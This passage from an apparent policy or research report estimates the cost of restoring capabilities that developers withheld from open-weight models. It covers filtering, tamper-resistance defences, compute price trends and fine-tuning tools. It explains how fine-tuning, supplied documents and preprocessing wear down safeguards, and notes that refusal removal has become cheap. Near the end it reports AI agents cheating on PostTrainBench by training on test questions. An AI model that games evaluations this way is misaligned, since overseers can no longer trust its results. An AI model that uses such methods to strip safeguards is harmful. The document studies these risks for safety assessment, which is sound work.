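The numbers are in millions of fine-tuning tokens. Glarou and Jaggi changed the settings for suppression and token filtering slightly at the largest size. Rathi and Radford found that, by their measure, token filtering left a model more than 200 times further behind than document filtering did. In these results, at a somewhat smaller size, token filtering only doubled the fine-tuning needed.

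Suppression resisted fine-tuning much better than document filtering, and its advantage grew with the size of the model, until undoing it took about 20 times as much fine-tuning. But Glarou and Jaggi call the amounts of fine-tuning small, and every method they tested failed within the training they allowed. Two million tokens is 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the model. By the usual rule of about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, training on them would take one H100 well under a minute.

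These figures cannot be compared with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. That paper tested models nearly seven times as large on a different subject, and its test was harder because the models had to answer questions instead of matching another model at predicting text. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a short novel and cannot contain much medicine, so a filtered model that catches up after training on so little text has probably learned the vocabulary and form of medical articles more than their content. Suppression also lasted longer when models were tested on questions. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned the largest suppressed model for about eight times the amount it needed to match on text, and it still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone.

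Researchers disagree on whether larger models are harder to restore. In the table, the number of tokens needed after document filtering hardly changes with model size, so computation grows only because each token takes more computation to process in a larger model. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models also needed more tokens, which they note conflicts with Rathi and Radford's findings. However, Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining, while the two language studies gave larger models more. None of these experiments used models with more than 7 billion weights, so they provide little evidence about models with hundreds of billions.

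Developers can also remove knowledge by confining it to a small part of the network during training and deleting that part before publication. Maiwald and colleagues point out that, unlike filtering, this produces two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else. It also makes restoration easier to measure, because anyone with access to both the restored model and the complete one can compare them. After filtering, the developer would have to train a second model to make that comparison.

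### Where filtering works and where it does not

Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering training text can build durable safeguards when it removes whole fields of science or engineering, but not when it removes narrower scientific topics or examples of a tendency, such as writing abusive text. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that tendencies are hard to filter out because they require no precise facts, so a model can pick them up from many sources or from a few examples in a prompt. Specialised knowledge, by contrast, comes from a small subset of documents, and without them the model has nowhere to get it.

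The explanation remains a hypothesis, and the quality of the filter matters too. Casper and colleagues cite work that found one implementation of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, the OpenAI models described earlier. They suspect that such results depend on implementation details, which developers rarely publish. They also leave open whether filtering can work for harmful capabilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. Filtering out everything about attacks would also remove much of what defenders need to know.

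In an imperfectly filtered model, part of the withheld capability may be hidden and part missing. Rosati and colleagues used a preprocessing step that let a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model learn almost as fast as the unfiltered version. This suggests that some of the filtered model's apparent resistance came from slow learning rather than from how much knowledge it lacked. The step shortened training, but someone still had to supply the withheld material, which both models were trained on.

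A capability is also missing when the developer withholds a component it needs. Mistral AI left the encoder out of the Voxtral release, so work on the published weights cannot uncover it. Restoring voice cloning requires training a new encoder, which takes recordings as well as computing power.

### The cost floor set by missing data

When a capability is missing, the data needed to add it can cost far more than the computation. *Deep Ignorance* reports fine-tuning models on an existing collection of 24,453 documents. That collection, its companion datasets and the related tests cost more than $200,000 to make, according to the paper, which estimates that gathering high-quality fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. If the data cost $20,000 and the computation $50, making the computation free would cut the total by about 0.25%.

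There is less evidence for this floor than for the compute figures. The researchers say that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset relates to what a model learns from it, and a cheap, badly organised collection might do nearly as well as an expensive one. They also deliberately collected harmless data, and they expect that experts in a dangerous subject would be harder to find, which would raise the floor.

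The subject also determines how far the cost can fall. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimate because most of the relevant protein sequences are already in public databases. For those models, the total cost is under $80 and can fall close to zero. The cost can also fall close to zero for medicine in Rathi and Radford's experiments, where the articles came from a free collection. If everything the filter removed can be downloaded, filtering mainly adds a compute cost, which falls over time.

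For this reason, Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data. They found that when they removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models lost ability mainly on those families and could not make up for it with what they had learned about others. Restoring the lost ability therefore requires the specific data the developer removed. Controlling access can keep the minimum cost of restoration high only while the data are scarce, because a dataset that somebody has already paid for costs almost nothing to copy.

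### Supplying the information at the time of use

Sometimes a person can supply a missing capability without training the model, by putting the missing text in the prompt or connecting the model to a search tool that finds it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a capability a model never learned "cannot be reactivated by a downstream user", but warns that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it.

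*Deep Ignorance* contains the main test of this. The researchers had another AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the summary and trivial with it. The filtered models lacked the knowledge to answer without the summaries but did well with them. Models that had gone through circuit breaking often failed even with the summaries, so the researchers recommend combining filtering with circuit breaking. No defence they tried withstood further training combined with supplied text.

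The test was easy because each summary contained the answer to its question. It does not show that a filtered model could assemble an answer scattered across many documents or notice that a document is wrong. The researchers also note that someone who can find the right text could read it themselves, in which case the model adds little. This argument is weaker for longer, more technical texts, since an untrained reader benefits more from a model that can explain them.

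Supplying a model with the relevant documents requires no training, so the cost is that of finding them. They often amount to a few pages, whereas fine-tuning might use hundreds of millions of tokens. If the stated level of quality requires only correct answers with documents at hand, filtering hardly raises the restoration cost, but if it requires correct answers without help, the full cost of data and training applies.

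### Defences that training wears down

A third approach leaves the capability in the weights and trains the model to resist attempts to bring it out, aiming to make further training fail or ruin the model's other abilities. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) continued training models with such defences, and all 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than the one they started from. Resistance at one training budget is therefore weak evidence of resistance at a larger one. The researchers ran each setting only once and used one dataset, and one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models.

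Casper and colleagues state that anyone can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can only make the work more onerous. Researchers report resistance in fine-tuning steps or tokens, but the number of steps or tokens that a given sum buys changes after release. Maiwald and colleagues calculated that a run on 305 million tokens costs $50, so a developer might decide that 305 million tokens is a reasonable test of what a person with $50 could do. If the price of computation halves, the same $50 buys 610 million tokens, and the developer has no evidence about how the safeguard holds up between 305 million and 610 million. A developer who wants the evidence to hold for several years has to test with the number of tokens that the same sum will buy at the end of that period.

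Extra computation helps more with restoring hidden capabilities than with teaching missing ones. Zloczower and colleagues varied the length of training but not the number of different examples, and longer training alone was enough to wear down defences around behaviour that the models could already produce. When the knowledge is missing, each repetition of the same documents adds less. The *Deep Ignorance* runs had already gone through their 24,453 documents twice, and someone with twice the computation would still need new documents to teach the model anything those did not contain.

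## How fast better algorithms and cheaper hardware lower the compute bill

After a release, better chips can lower p, the price of a chip-hour in the formula for restoration cost, and better training methods can lower h, the number of chip-hours needed. Published estimates of the gain from better methods range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. But almost all describe training a new model from scratch, while someone restoring a withheld capability usually starts from weights the developer has already trained.

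### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little computation a training method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. If one method reaches a certain test score with 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP and a later method needs only 3 × 10²⁰ for the same score, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

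The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to run old and new methods side by side. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 with 15 popular open-source models and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, objects in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that the result depends on the performance target. Progress looks small if the target is easy, because an early model can reach it with somewhat more computation, and enormous if the target is hard, because an early model might need an almost unlimited amount.

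The usual estimate for language models, that better algorithms bring a gain of about three times a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 and compared models by how well they predicted text from two standard collections. They then fitted a formula to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation. The computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The 95 per cent interval is 5 to 14 months, or gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. The estimate covers only pretraining.

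Later researchers used benchmarks, which are closer to what people want from a model. Epoch AI's article *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100 per cent, so a benchmark separates models only while they score somewhere in the middle. The 2025 paper of the same name places the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark on one scale, so that models that never took the same test can be compared. Its main method gave a gain of 6 times a year, with intervals for different families of models running from 2 to 50. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of such estimates, a simpler regression in the same paper gave 20 times a year, and direct comparisons of models gave about 10.

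The highest estimate measures a different quantity, the rate at which the computation needed to reach a level of ability falls after one developer has reached it. It comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. For each of several ability levels on an index of benchmark scores, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training computation than any model before them, and drew a line through them. Averaging the slopes, with weights he chose by judgement, gave a fall of about 60 times a year, or a halving every two months. The median slope was only 16 times a year. Epoch AI's review lists his overall guess as 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

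### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates count different things as training computation. *Distillation* means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. In Epoch AI's example, the small model DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the training computation. Researchers normally leave out the teacher's computation, which makes distillation look like a huge gain in efficiency. Distillation does reduce the computation needed by a developer who is catching up and can use an existing teacher, but the first developer to reach a new level of ability has no such teacher.

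Benchmark scores can also overstate progress. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that developers tune later models more closely to the tests, and that test questions leak into training data over time. The same commenter thought that estimates from pretraining alone understate progress because they miss distillation and post-training, and judged a factor of 3 per year too low for catching up.

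Another reason is that each trend line rests on only a few models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Repeated every month for a year, that gain would multiply to 5¹², or about 244 million. Epoch AI treats such results as outliers, but less extreme coincidences are hard to spot with so few models per line. Fitting a formula to all the data instead makes the estimate depend on the formula's assumptions. In an earlier paper, the review's author had assumed that every laboratory's methods were equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

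Newer work has not narrowed the range much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that nearly agree, with halving times of 6, 7½ and 8 months. The 8 months is Ho and colleagues' figure, and the 6 months is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The 7½ months comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), in which Gundlach and colleagues studied the price of running models instead of the cost of training them. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The factor was about 3 a year, equivalent to halving every 7½ months, when they looked only at open models, to exclude the effects of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The agreement is therefore partly a coincidence, since a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

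Epoch AI's review estimates that the gain from better algorithms, including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The review describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy" and expresses confidence only that the gain is several times a year.

The review also doubts that better algorithms explain most of the gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10 times a year, efficiency would have risen a million-fold in that time, yet the two models' designs are not that different. Epoch AI suspects that much of the difference comes from better training data. Developers now filter web text heavily, write synthetic examples aimed at the skills they want, and spend billions of dollars on data. If Epoch AI is right, some of what people call algorithmic progress is spending that has moved from computation to data, and it would fall under d in the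 restoration-cost formula.

### Whether small training runs gain as much

Most of these estimates come from models that large companies trained with very large budgets. Restoration runs are far smaller. The 10,000-step fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. That is thousands of times less than the 10²³ FLOP of a very large pretraining run.

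In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gain from better algorithms depends on the size of the training run. They trained Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design, with budgets between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP. The Transformer's advantage grew with the budget. To reach the same prediction error, it needed 6.3 times less computation than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the curves to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, or 2.23 times a year.

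Much less of the gain is available at small budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP could be as little as 20-fold over the whole period, less than the gain from hardware. They also found that algorithmic progress came in a few jumps. At 2023 compute levels, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from Chinchilla scaling, which divides the budget better between a larger model and more training text. The many smaller improvements they tested added little.

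The 20,000 figure is very uncertain because it extrapolates to 10²³ FLOP, five powers of ten beyond the experiments. The experiments also didn't test improvements in post-training or data, and the paper takes its estimate for data from earlier work. But the small-scale figures don't depend on the extrapolation, and their scale is closer to that of a restoration run.

A more basic reason these gains don't reach someone fine-tuning a published model is that they have to keep the design the developer chose before release, along with the amount of training text relative to the model's size. If an improvement as large as the Transformer arrives in 2028, it will reduce the compute needed to train new models, but the weights released in 2026 will still have the old design.

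### Buying a chip and renting one

Hardware improvements do lower the compute bill for a fixed release, because fine-tuning runs on whatever chips are available. How much they lower it depends on whether one measures the price of buying chips or of renting them.

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* combined sales and purchase prices for 24 AI chips to estimate how much computing speed a dollar bought in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025. After inflation, speed per dollar rose 49 per cent a year (90 per cent interval 36 to 66 per cent), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave the same rate on 5 November 2026. Speed per dollar grew only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100.

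Almost all of the gain in speed per dollar came from newer chips, since older ones barely got cheaper. Epoch AI prices an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, reports in *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) that sellers were asking $25,000 to $35,000 for one in July 2026. The best Blackwell chip in the data, the GB300, gave 2.33 times as much speed per dollar as the H100 did at its 2025 price. That figure uses peak speeds from the manufacturer's specifications, and actual training is slower by an amount that depends on the software and the model.

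Someone who needs a chip for ten hours will usually rent it. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives two series of hourly rental prices for one H100. The composite index combines advertised prices from cloud companies and marketplaces with a survey of contracts. The other series shows the middle half of prices in one-year contracts.

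| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | no figure | $2.10–2.70 |

From late 2023 to spring 2026, the price of an hour on the same chip fell about 30 per cent a year by the composite index, but only about 8 per cent a year by the midpoint of one-year contracts. Nearly all of the fall came before October 2025. After that, the composite index stayed flat while contract prices rose. The index may not reflect the rise because companies that rent out chips by the hour seldom change their list prices and run out of chips instead. H100s rented by the hour sold out in February 2026 and stayed sold out through April,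 so customers couldn't count on getting one at the listed price.

### What shortages did to rents in 2026

A shortage of memory chips explains part of the rise. SemiAnalysis reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that first-quarter 2026 contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading for about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the memory had cost them. Some companies that rent out computing power then delayed or abandoned new data centres, which kept chips off the market. At the same time, demand for AI services jumped. One-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, nearly 40 per cent. SemiAnalysis doesn't separate the effects of memory prices and demand.

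The evidence that power shortages raised rents is weaker. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market report from September 2026, calls slow construction of power supply a key constraint on computing capacity, but it does not connect any particular price rise to power. A power shortage would raise rents by delaying new data centres, just as expensive memory did, so the two effects can't be separated using the price data.

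GPU rents kept rising through most of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from the GPU price tracker Ornn showing that H100 rents had risen 35 per cent since January and H200 rents 160 per cent. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had at the start of the year. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that in November, Nvidia's chief financial officer said customers renewing long rentals of H100-generation chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. She also said that the price of tokens from AI services had fallen nearly 60 per cent since May, so tokens can get cheaper while chip rents rise.

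In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Nebius, a company that rents out GPUs, had raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October (Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* lists the new rates). Someone renting one chip for one night probably couldn't get the $2.74 price, because the index gives more weight to large rentals.

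By late November rents were falling. The hourly price of a B300, a Blackwell chip, had risen from $4.55 a year earlier to $7.72 at the end of October, then dropped to $7.19, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The US government had just said it would require permission for shipments of advanced chips to four South-east Asian countries and would soon restrict Chinese firms' remote access to such chips. Asian data centres that had counted on Chinese customers expected to lose them and began offering their spare capacity to American buyers. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, summarising a report by the technology news site The Information, cites an executive who said multi-year rents for some of the most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. Most of the other falls it lists were smaller, such as an 8.8 per cent fall in the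 on-demand price of the B200 between 8 and 24 November.

Cloud GPU rental prices rose for newer chips and fell for the oldest ones. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracked posted prices at 75 providers from October 2024 to November 2026. The median hourly price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released since 2024 and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023. It fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips. The mix of chips on offer also changed, which may explain part of each price change.

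For a small restoration run, these price swings amount to a few dollars. The 10,000-step run that Maiwald and colleagues priced at $50 would have cost $45 at Nebius's list price for an H200 in September 2026 and $54 in October. QLoRA often saves enough memory for the job to fit on consumer cards, in which case it may not need a data-centre chip. SMM quotes a rental price of 1.92 yuan an hour, roughly a quarter of a dollar, for the RTX 4090, a 24 GB gaming card. Rents matter much more for restorations that need thousands of chip-hours. A developer who assumed in late 2025 that rents would keep falling would have been wrong for most of the following year.

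### The cost of matching GPT-2

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, has tracked the fixed target of matching GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-weight language model OpenAI trained in 2019. He checks for a match with CORE, a score that combines 22 tests. GPT-2 scores 0.2565.

The cost of training a model to match GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in the seven years to January 2026, or about 2.5-fold per year, according to Karpathy's calculations, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000 in total. Karpathy's own training program, nanochat, beat GPT-2's score after 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73.

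| Date | Chips | Hours | Price per chip-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 TPU v3 | 168 | $8 | $43,000 |
| October 2025 | 8 H100 | 12 | $3 | $288 |
| January 2026 | 8 H100 | 3.04 | $3 | $73 |
| March 2026 | 8 H100 | 2.02 | $3 | $48 |
| Latest record | 8 H100 | 1.65 | $3 | $40 |

The October 2025 row comes from Willison, in *nanochat*. The latest record comes from *Train your own ChatGPT* (2026), a blog post by the software company Apidog. The post gives the cost as $48, but that matches the two-hour run. The record run took 1.65 hours, which comes to about $40 at Karpathy's assumed price of $24 an hour for eight chips. At the October 2026 prices above, the same 13.2 chip-hours would cost between $36 and $59.

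Splitting the 600-fold fall between hardware and software takes some guesswork. In Epoch AI's chip data, the GB300 has 37 times the speed per dollar of Nvidia's 2016 P100, so an H100 has about 16 times. The chips OpenAI used in 2019 were newer than the P100 and probably better value, so hardware should account for less than a factor of 16. That leaves a factor of at least 37 for better software and data together, or 1.7 times a year. The split assumes that rents followed purchase prices, which they did only loosely in 2026.

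A few later runs fit Epoch AI's suspicion that better data accounts for much of the progress. Between January and early February 2026, a more compact number format, larger batches and other small changes cut training time by 9 per cent, from 3.04 to 2.76 hours. On 4 March, switching the training text to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, cut it by 27 per cent, to 2.02 hours.

The GPT-2 series also shows that a small, fixed target can gain much less than the general estimates suggest. At Ho and colleagues' rate of 2.8 times a year, better methods alone would have cut the cost by a factor of about 1,450 in seven years. It actually fell by a factor of 600, even with cheaper hardware. The difference fits Gundlach and colleagues' findings, since GPT-2 was already a Transformer and could not gain from that switch. GPT-2's training run was also small. According to a copy of nanochat's documentation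 hosted by Mintlify, the January run used 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, only about three times the computation of the *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning run. Karpathy's work is also a single project, so a cheaper way to match GPT-2 may already exist.

The drop from 12 hours to about 3 between October and January happened on the same kind of chip at the same price. Karpathy had built the October version as a simple, readable program that could train a chatbot for about $100, and matching GPT-2 cheaply became a separate goal. Much of the saving on a particular target may come when somebody decides to pursue it, and a yearly average can't predict when that will happen.

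### What carries over to a fixed release

Even the GPT-2 series covers training from scratch, so Karpathy could change the model's design and size and all of its training text. Someone restoring a capability to a published model can change only what happens after release. They benefit from newer chips, software that makes better use of them, better training settings and better-chosen examples. They can also use distillation, but only if another model already has the capability and they can get its outputs.

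If methods improve by a factor of 2.8 a year and hardware by a factor of 1.49, training a new model to a fixed level becomes about 75 times cheaper in three years. If fine-tuning gains only from the hardware, it becomes 3.3 times cheaper, or less if rental prices rise as they did in 2026. Better fine-tuning methods would lower the cost further, but nobody has measured by how much per year. Epoch AI says there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend.

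Most estimates for post-training don't measure how much cheaper it has become to teach a released model something its developer left out. One from 2023, listed by Epoch AI, measures how much more capable individual post-training techniques can make a model, and puts the gain from each as equivalent to 5 to 30 times as much training computation. Anthropic's safety policy gives an informal estimate of 3 times a year for post-training, without the reasoning behind it.

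According to one published estimate, the computing time needed to remove a model's refusal training fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024. The estimate compares models with equal benchmark scores, so part of the reduction comes from newer models being smaller. Someone with a particular 2022 model would not get that part of the reduction, because switching to a smaller model would replace the original instead of restoring it.

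Fine-tuning can also become cheaper in a single step, as it did when Rosati and colleagues preprocessed a filtered model. A yearly rate would spread such a gain over several years, but anyone who knows the method gets all of it at once.

The faster rates apply more fully when the developer has withheld a whole component. Someone rebuilding Voxtral's voice-cloning encoder can choose any design and training data, as long as the encoder's output works with the published part of the model. The compute bill for a missing encoder could therefore fall faster than the bill for a missing subject, even if the encoder costs far more to rebuild at release.

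## Shared recipes, tools and ready-made restored models

Cheaper chips lower only the compute part of the cost of restoring a capability. The labour and data costs fall mostly because people publish training scripts, collections of examples and tools that do some of the work. Sometimes they publish a restored model, which others can use without doing any restoration themselves.

### Reducing a cost and sharing it

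Chan and colleagues distinguished two ways fine-tuning could become accessible to more people. *Cost reduction* lowers the total cost of reaching a given ability, as LoRA, 4-bit storage and better synthetic data do. *Cost sharing* splits the total among many people, though the total stays the same or even rises.

Their first example of cost sharing is decentralised training, in which people connect chips in different places over slow networks to train one model. One project they cite used a network 100 times slower than a data centre's and took 1.7 to 3.5 times as long to train. Their second example is composition, in which several people each fine-tune the same base model for a different skill and then combine the results. Researchers had already combined a model trained on a language with one trained on a task, and the result could do the task in that language.

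Sharing the cost makes little difference to the restorations described so far, since one group can easily pay for them alone. Restoring Chameleon's image generation, for example, cost $8. Sharing could matter for a missing encoder that needs $600,000 of computation.

After one group pays the full cost of restoring a capability and publishes its recipe or finished model, everyone who comes later pays a fraction of that cost or nothing.

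### Recipes and libraries

In 2023 Chan and colleagues expected writing the training code to be a fairly minor barrier, because tutorials and open-source tools were already plentiful. This has largely come true. A fine-tuning library contains the whole training procedure, so the user only chooses a model, a dataset and the settings. Some libraries, such as Axolotl, read these from one configuration file. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to fine-tune small models without starter code. Every agent based its main method on a ready-made trainer from Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest site for sharing models.

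Getting a good result from the library takes more skill than starting it. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much written advice helps. The researchers had leading AI models carry out fine-tuning tasks, listed the mistakes the models kept making, and added instructions for avoiding them. They compared 100 sessions from before the change with 100 from after it.

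| | Basic instructions | With the added advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions good enough to keep | 42 | 56 |
| Training attempts per session | 11.9 | 9.3 |
| Sessions whose model did not end its answers properly | 23 | 14 |
| Sessions with too little training data | 22 | 3 |
| Sessions that produced no final model | 4 | 0 |

The agents needed 22 per cent fewer attempts, yet slightly more of them improved the model, 3.3 per session instead of 3.1. The rise from 42 to 56 overstates the benefit of the advice, because the team discarded sessions partly for mistakes that the advice warned against. The subjects were AI agents, so people may save a different amount of time.

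Many people share a model without sharing the recipe. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that a third had no description at all. The median description was 238 words long, and descriptions tended to get shorter with each round of modification. Someone who downloads a poorly described model can use it but may not learn enough to repeat the work on a newer one.

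### Hosted fine-tuning

Unlike a library, a hosted service also supplies the chips. Thinking Machines, whose LoRA experiments appear above, announced one called Tinker on 1 October 2025. It was free at first and open only to invited users (Crouse, 2025, *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product*), and it opened to everyone on 12 December (SiliconANGLE, 2025, *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available*).

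Users of Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, write a short Python program, and the service allocates the GPUs, schedules the work and saves the results. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists a Qwen model with 235 billion weights among those Tinker supports. At QLoRA's 0.65 bytes per weight, fine-tuning that model at home would take seven consumer graphics cards and someone able to make them work together. According to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, a profile by an investment research firm, Tinker charges by the token, lets users download what they have trained, and has supported models that take images as input since January 2026.

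No independent measurement of the time Tinker saves seems to exist, so any figure would rest on the account of its maker, Thinking Machines Lab. VentureBeat quotes Mira Murati, the company's founder, as saying that Tinker handles the complexity of training across many chips. *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Launches First Product, Tinker API* reports that groups at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried it before the launch.

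The operator of a hosted fine-tuning service can also check what customers are doing and, as Chan and colleagues pointed out, filter their training data. This is a safeguard for a closed model because customers can't fine-tune it anywhere else. With an open-weight model, someone turned away by the service can still download the model and fine-tune it with a library on a rented chip, so the check only adds inconvenience and some labour.

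### Open datasets and synthetic data

The availability of fine-tuning data depends heavily on the subject, as Chan and colleagues expected. For school mathematics, one of the agents that Gao and colleagues trained improved its results by switching to two free collections, MetaMathQA and OpenMathInstruct-2, and then filtering them. But for the specialised biology in *Deep Ignorance*, the data cost far more than the computation.

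*Synthetic data* (examples written by an AI model) could lower the cost where no free collection exists. In 2023 researchers disagreed about whether it worked. Some found that training a small model on a larger model's answers made it sound better without making it more accurate. Chan and colleagues thought it plausible that synthetic data would become more effective over time.

Some later results support them. Wizwand's *General Reasoning Average on PostTrainBench*, an automatically compiled leaderboard from May 2026, lists scores for GLM-4.7, a language model from China, working as a fine-tuning agent. It scored 31.9 with ANDES, a tool for generating training data, and about 20 without it. These figures come from the makers of ANDES and apparently cover only one small base model.

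More synthetic data is not always better. Gao and colleagues counted it as a fault when over 90 per cent of the training data was synthetic, which happened in 22 of their first 100 sessions. One strong agent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, used distillation from a larger model in 10 of 28 runs. Six of those runs were for tests of creative writing and health advice, which are graded by another AI model. That model might reward a confident, polished style, so the gains don't show whether the answers were better or only sounded better.

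Like distillation, generating synthetic data requires another model that already has the withheld capability. If that model is open, the person could use it directly, and the partial release adds little risk. If it is closed, the company that runs it may refuse the requests or notice them. Synthetic data therefore lowers the cost of restoring the capability most when a closed model has it and the operator guards it poorly.

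### AI agents in place of expertise

In experiments by Rank and colleagues, each agent had ten hours, one H100 and internet access to raise a base model's score on one of seven tests without human help. The base models had 1.7 to 4 billion weights. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 worked on a model that scored zero on a programming test. The agent found a public dataset, wrote a script to remove any test questions from it, and started training on 203,178 examples. Training hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was only 38 per cent complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, completed training, tracked down a missing file that stopped the model from loading, and then trained again. The model's final score was 37.3 per cent. Claude usage fees came to $4.62, and the GPU cost at most about $30.

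A person with no machine-learning experience could have given the same instructions, so the agent did work that would otherwise have counted as skilled labour. But the model's ability improved by less than 37 points. Without any training, the four base models averaged 31.5 per cent on that test when their prompts included a few worked examples. Much of the agents' improvement came from teaching models to answer in the right format. Over all seven tests, the best agent scored 23.2, while the developers' own fine-tuned versions scored 51.1. The untrained models scored 18.1 with worked examples and 7.5 without.

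Agents did better on narrow targets. One raised a Google model's score at calling software functions to 89 per cent, against 67 per cent for Google's own fine-tuned version. Google had used far more computation but was aiming to improve many abilities at once. Restoring a withheld capability is usually a narrow target too, so this comparison may be a better guide to it than the average. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions. Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to catch this and gave those runs the untrained model's score, though they warn that the judge can miss cheating or flag runs that didn't cheat.

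Scores rose quickly, from 9.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 23.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 about half a year later. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33.8 on a version of the benchmark that its makers tightened against cheating in July 2026, in results that Gao and colleagues reproduce.

Rank and colleagues suggest that agents are good at simple fine-tuning because their training data includes many examples of it from the internet. If so, publishing a recipe also helps people who never read it but use agents trained on it. The agents' choices also fit another prediction by Chan and colleagues, that people with few resources would mostly use *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model on example answers and is simpler than reinforcement learning. Every agent used it as the main method. Only the Claude agents added reinforcement learning, and Sonnet 4.6, which did so most often, used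 it in a third of its tasks.

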